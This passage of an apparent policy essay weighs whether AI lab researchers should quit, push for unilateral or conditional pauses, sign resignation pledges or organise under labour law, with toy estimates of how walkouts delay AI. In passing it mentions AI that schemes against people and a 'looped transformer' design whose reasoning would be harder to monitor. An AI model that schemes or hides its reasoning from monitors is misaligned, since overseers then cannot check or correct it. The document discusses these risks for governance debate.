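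Mowshowitz thinks people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. He doesn't think moral rules settle every case, and he accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and decide to stay, but he objects to pretending that staying is morally harmless.

### Whether a company should stop

Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is mainly concerned with companies and countries. He starts from a rule he learned partly from Alexander's own essays, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A plan to race because "we are the good guys" fails this test, because every competitor can adopt it. He thinks Alexander's case for such a plan, though much more thoughtful, amounts in practice to the same thing as the more openly nationalist case for speeding up AI.

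Buterin also borrows Alexander's idea of an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right. Honest debate is an example, since true things are easier to prove than false ones. Building powerful AI first works equally well for whoever does it, so people who are right would win that way only by coincidence.

Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first, and failing that a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks American party politics is vicious, but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war, but wouldn't ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs.

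Pace thinks the AI race is unusual because the careful side is building the same dangerous thing, and that these comparisons leave this out. He imagines Mexican drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arming themselves to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether the government, if it managed to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it as well.

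Which set of comparisons fits depends on what one believes will happen if the careful company wins. If Anthropic would very probably make superintelligence safe and its rivals would not, its position is like that of Ukraine, whose supporters don't expect a Ukrainian victory to kill everyone. If Anthropic and its rivals each have a high chance of failing, Pace's militia is the better comparison. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet, and isn't clearly on track to get one, counts in favour of Pace's comparison.

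Some of Alexander's comparisons also confuse companies with the people who work for them. A Democratic candidate who drops out halfway through the race lets the opponent win, but a campaign worker can resign without having that effect, and may even push the candidate to behave better by doing so. So an argument that Anthropic should not close down doesn't show that any particular engineer should stay.

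The researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a pause by one company. In the version Irving prefers, a lab announces that it has stopped capabilities research and defines for itself what this covers. It moves the staff to alignment and products, so it keeps its people and can still earn money. If other companies don't follow, it starts training again.

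Such a pause risks much less than shutting down for good. If a lab paused for three months and no others joined, it would lose at most three months of its lead and gain three months of extra safety work. A lab with a lead of only a few weeks could still fall behind, so the idea suits one that is comfortably ahead.

Alexander prefers to ask companies to promise that they will pause if others do. Irving doesn't think this promise is always easier to get. A company that makes it must later judge, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals have paused, and companies seldom act on evidence like that. Irving's version also gives employees something to ask for without anyone having to resign.

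### How a careful lab comes to race

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He quit in about August 2026. Three months later, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he no longer felt confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

He believes Anthropic's founders were sincere and traces the trouble to that sincerity. People who think their company is the most likely to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and they can then justify one compromise after another. At first, he writes, Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally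 under certain conditions.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, which include moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. But he thinks it has sped up the race significantly, because it advanced the frontier itself, Chinese developers trained their models on its models' answers, and OpenAI and Google came under more pressure to concentrate on self-improving AI. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he judged that its benefits probably outweighed its part in the race, but Zarkesh came to doubt that after almost two years working there.

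His most original point is that Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of their competitors. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead, so the better OpenAI looks, the harder it is to defend racing against it. Zarkesh noticed the same thing in himself. He says he didn't see how far he had been reasoning towards a comfortable conclusion until he had left.

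This is a serious problem for Plan C. The careful companies are supposed to race because they distrust their rivals, then pause together at the most dangerous moment, which takes a great deal of trust. Even with outside evaluators, they will have to judge whether competitors are keeping to the spirit of the agreement, and years of assuming the worst about each other will leave them poorly prepared to do that.

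One hopeful sign for Zarkesh is that OpenAI published its pretraining losses, which labs normally keep secret, without any assurance that others would do the same. He admits that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on pretraining loss, and that pretraining loss is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic has also published a loss curve, so the two companies can exchange at least some sensitive information.

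The letter is one person's account, and Zarkesh formed parts of it during hundreds of conversations after he left, many of them with people at other labs and in AI safety. Those people could have influenced him as much as his former colleagues could. But his history of Anthropic's strategy doesn't depend on his feelings about it, and outsiders can check some of that history against the company's published policies.

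### Bengio's appeal

In an open letter in Transformer, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, asked lab employees to leave. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years, until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

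Bengio acknowledges that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, and says he doesn't judge those who stay. But he thinks the companies' safety work is failing to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model out. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because only it would use AI morally. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had resigned themselves to the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, but Bengio responds that they do have a choice.

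Bengio offers them somewhere to go: his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and doesn't scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio says it now lacks time and people. He may be biased because he is recruiting for his own organisation, but naming a specific place to work makes his appeal more practical than a general call to quit.

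The case for moving to LawZero is much stronger for capabilities researchers than for safety researchers. An average capabilities researcher who moves there both stops speeding up AI and starts doing safety work. A safety researcher who moves adds only the difference between what they achieve at LawZero and what they achieved at the lab, which may be negative if their work needs a frontier model.

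### Refusal as a shared policy

Most of the calculations so far assume that one person leaves and everyone else stays. If many people left together, the delay per person would be larger. If newcomers make up for four-fifths of an average researcher's work, that researcher's departure delays transformative AI by 14 minutes for each year they stay away. At that rate, 1,000 departures would cause a delay of about ten days a year. But no lab could quickly find 1,000 good replacements, and on the earlier estimates, losing 1,000 of 3,000 researchers would cause a delay of 51 to 122 days a year, depending on whether chips can substitute for people.

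Companies also make concessions in large steps, which people miss if they consider only their own labour. Suppose a lab will accept a slowdown worth ten days once 30 of its key researchers are ready to leave. The lab won't slow down until the thirtieth speaks up. Someone with a 1% chance of being the thirtieth would delay transformative AI by an expected 2.4 hours, about twice the effect of an average researcher's year of work.

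Nobody wants to be the first to resign if the other 29 may not follow. A participant in the 2022 thread proposed a pledge to work only for organisations that meet set safety standards. The pledge could avoid this problem if it took effect only after enough people had signed. Nobody would give up anything until then, and afterwards a company that wanted to hire the signatories would have to meet the standard. The signatories would need to agree on the standard in advance, find someone to check it, and keep their word when a good job offer arrived. More than 1,000 employees signed the July statement, but signing was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

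Companies face the same difficulty with each other. Rodriguez says that every week one company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first, even if all would prefer a slowdown.

Some campaigners want to use shame to discourage people from working at AI labs. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty, argues in Liron Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Stigma can make a norm effective by deterring people from breaking it. Shapira, who interviewed Elmore and supports her group, worries that stigma may alienate allies for little benefit. It might also make lab employees less willing to talk to outsiders, which would hurt the evaluators who depend on them.

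Alexander's objection is strongest against refusal as a policy for everyone who is worried. If the most worried third of researchers leave, everyone who remains is less worried than those who left. The policy then has to slow the labs enough to compensate for making them less careful. Refusing particular projects, or threatening to leave together unless the company changes course, avoids much of this loss of caution because the worried people stay at the labs.

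### Unions without the name

Astral Codex Ten proposes that employees who stay should organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees. They wouldn't have to form a recognised union, because the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on organising at work, protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two employees acting together over working conditions. A company may not fire people for belonging to such a group, talking to its members, planning demands or striking over working conditions.

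Many safety demands are also about working conditions. Employees could ask for protection for whistleblowers, outside audits or more staff on safety teams. They could also object that self-improving AI will take their jobs, an argument that might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction.

The protection has limits:

- Employees can strike over an issue that has nothing to do with their work, but the company may then fire them for it.
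- The risk that AI destroys the world probably doesn't count as a working condition, because it would harm everyone else just as much.
- Even in a lawful strike over working conditions, a company can hire replacements and afterwards say that the jobs are taken.
- A recognised majority union can make the company bargain but not agree, and has less freedom to campaign on other subjects.

The Act also excludes supervisors, which may leave out some of the senior researchers a lab would least want to lose, and it doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London. Astral Codex Ten argues that these gaps matter less at an AI lab than at a coffee chain, which can easily replace its staff.

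Staff groups might also make agreements that their employers can't. Companies that slow down together risk breaking competition law, while agreements between unions get less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, because they fear Anthropic will do it first. Staff at each company could promise to refuse the work if staff at the other do too. Astral Codex Ten admits that this example may be on the edge of legality, especially if the chief executives had quietly arranged it. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the system, but the agreement would give governments a standard to start from.

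An employee organisation could also make a company's promises more believable, since someone inside would notice if the company broke them. It might make dismissals harder too. The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Wiblin cites, suggests OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers resulted from a leak investigation, and Astral Codex Ten believes the accusations against them were false. Colleagues who had already organised could have demanded the evidence.

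Pressure can also win concessions without a formal organisation behind it. Wiblin describes a federal AI bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the parts that overrode state laws. The changes it described would still not let states stop a training run, so Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting.

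Astral Codex Ten suggests that people thinking about leaving first use the threat of quitting to ask for a specific change. It also recommends getting independent legal advice from Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, before quitting or leaking. Employees often underestimate how easily a company can identify them. Some companies check how many times each person opened a leaked document, on the theory that people reread what troubles them. Someone who complains internally and later leaks the same complaint is also easy to trace.

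### Leverage that automation may remove

All of these methods work because labs need their researchers. Astral Codex Ten warns that self-improving AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and that they may never again have as much power as they do now.

The earlier model of research tasks shared between people and AI agents can also show what a walkout would do. The table is illustrative and assumes that a third of the researchers leave while the agents keep working.

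| Tasks agents can do | Agent work per unit of human work before the walkout | Fall in effective research labour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 10 | 31% |
| 90% | 10 | 5% |

While AI agents can do only half of the tasks, a walkout hurts the company more as the agents get faster, because the remaining researchers can't keep up with them. Once agents can do 90% of the tasks, losing a third of its researchers barely affects the company.

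People still supply nearly all of OpenAI's main ideas, so the researchers who choose what to try have a lot of leverage for now. If a conditional pledge or a staff organisation takes a year to set up, many of its members might be easy to replace by then.
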